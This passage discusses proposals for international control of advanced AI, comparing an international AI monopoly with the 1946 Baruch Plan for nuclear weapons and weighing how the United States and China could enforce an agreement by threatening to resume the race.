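Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, in which a single organization controls the most advanced AI. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested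 its own bomb in 1949. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell which model would be most feasible for AI.

No outside authority could police the United States and China, so they would have to police each other. In most cases, their only believable punishment would be to end the agreement and resume the race, as the United States did with its missile treaty with Russia in 2019. That threat could deter a government that fears the race more than it wants to win it, but only if its rival catches it cheating early. It would do little to deter a government that expects to win.
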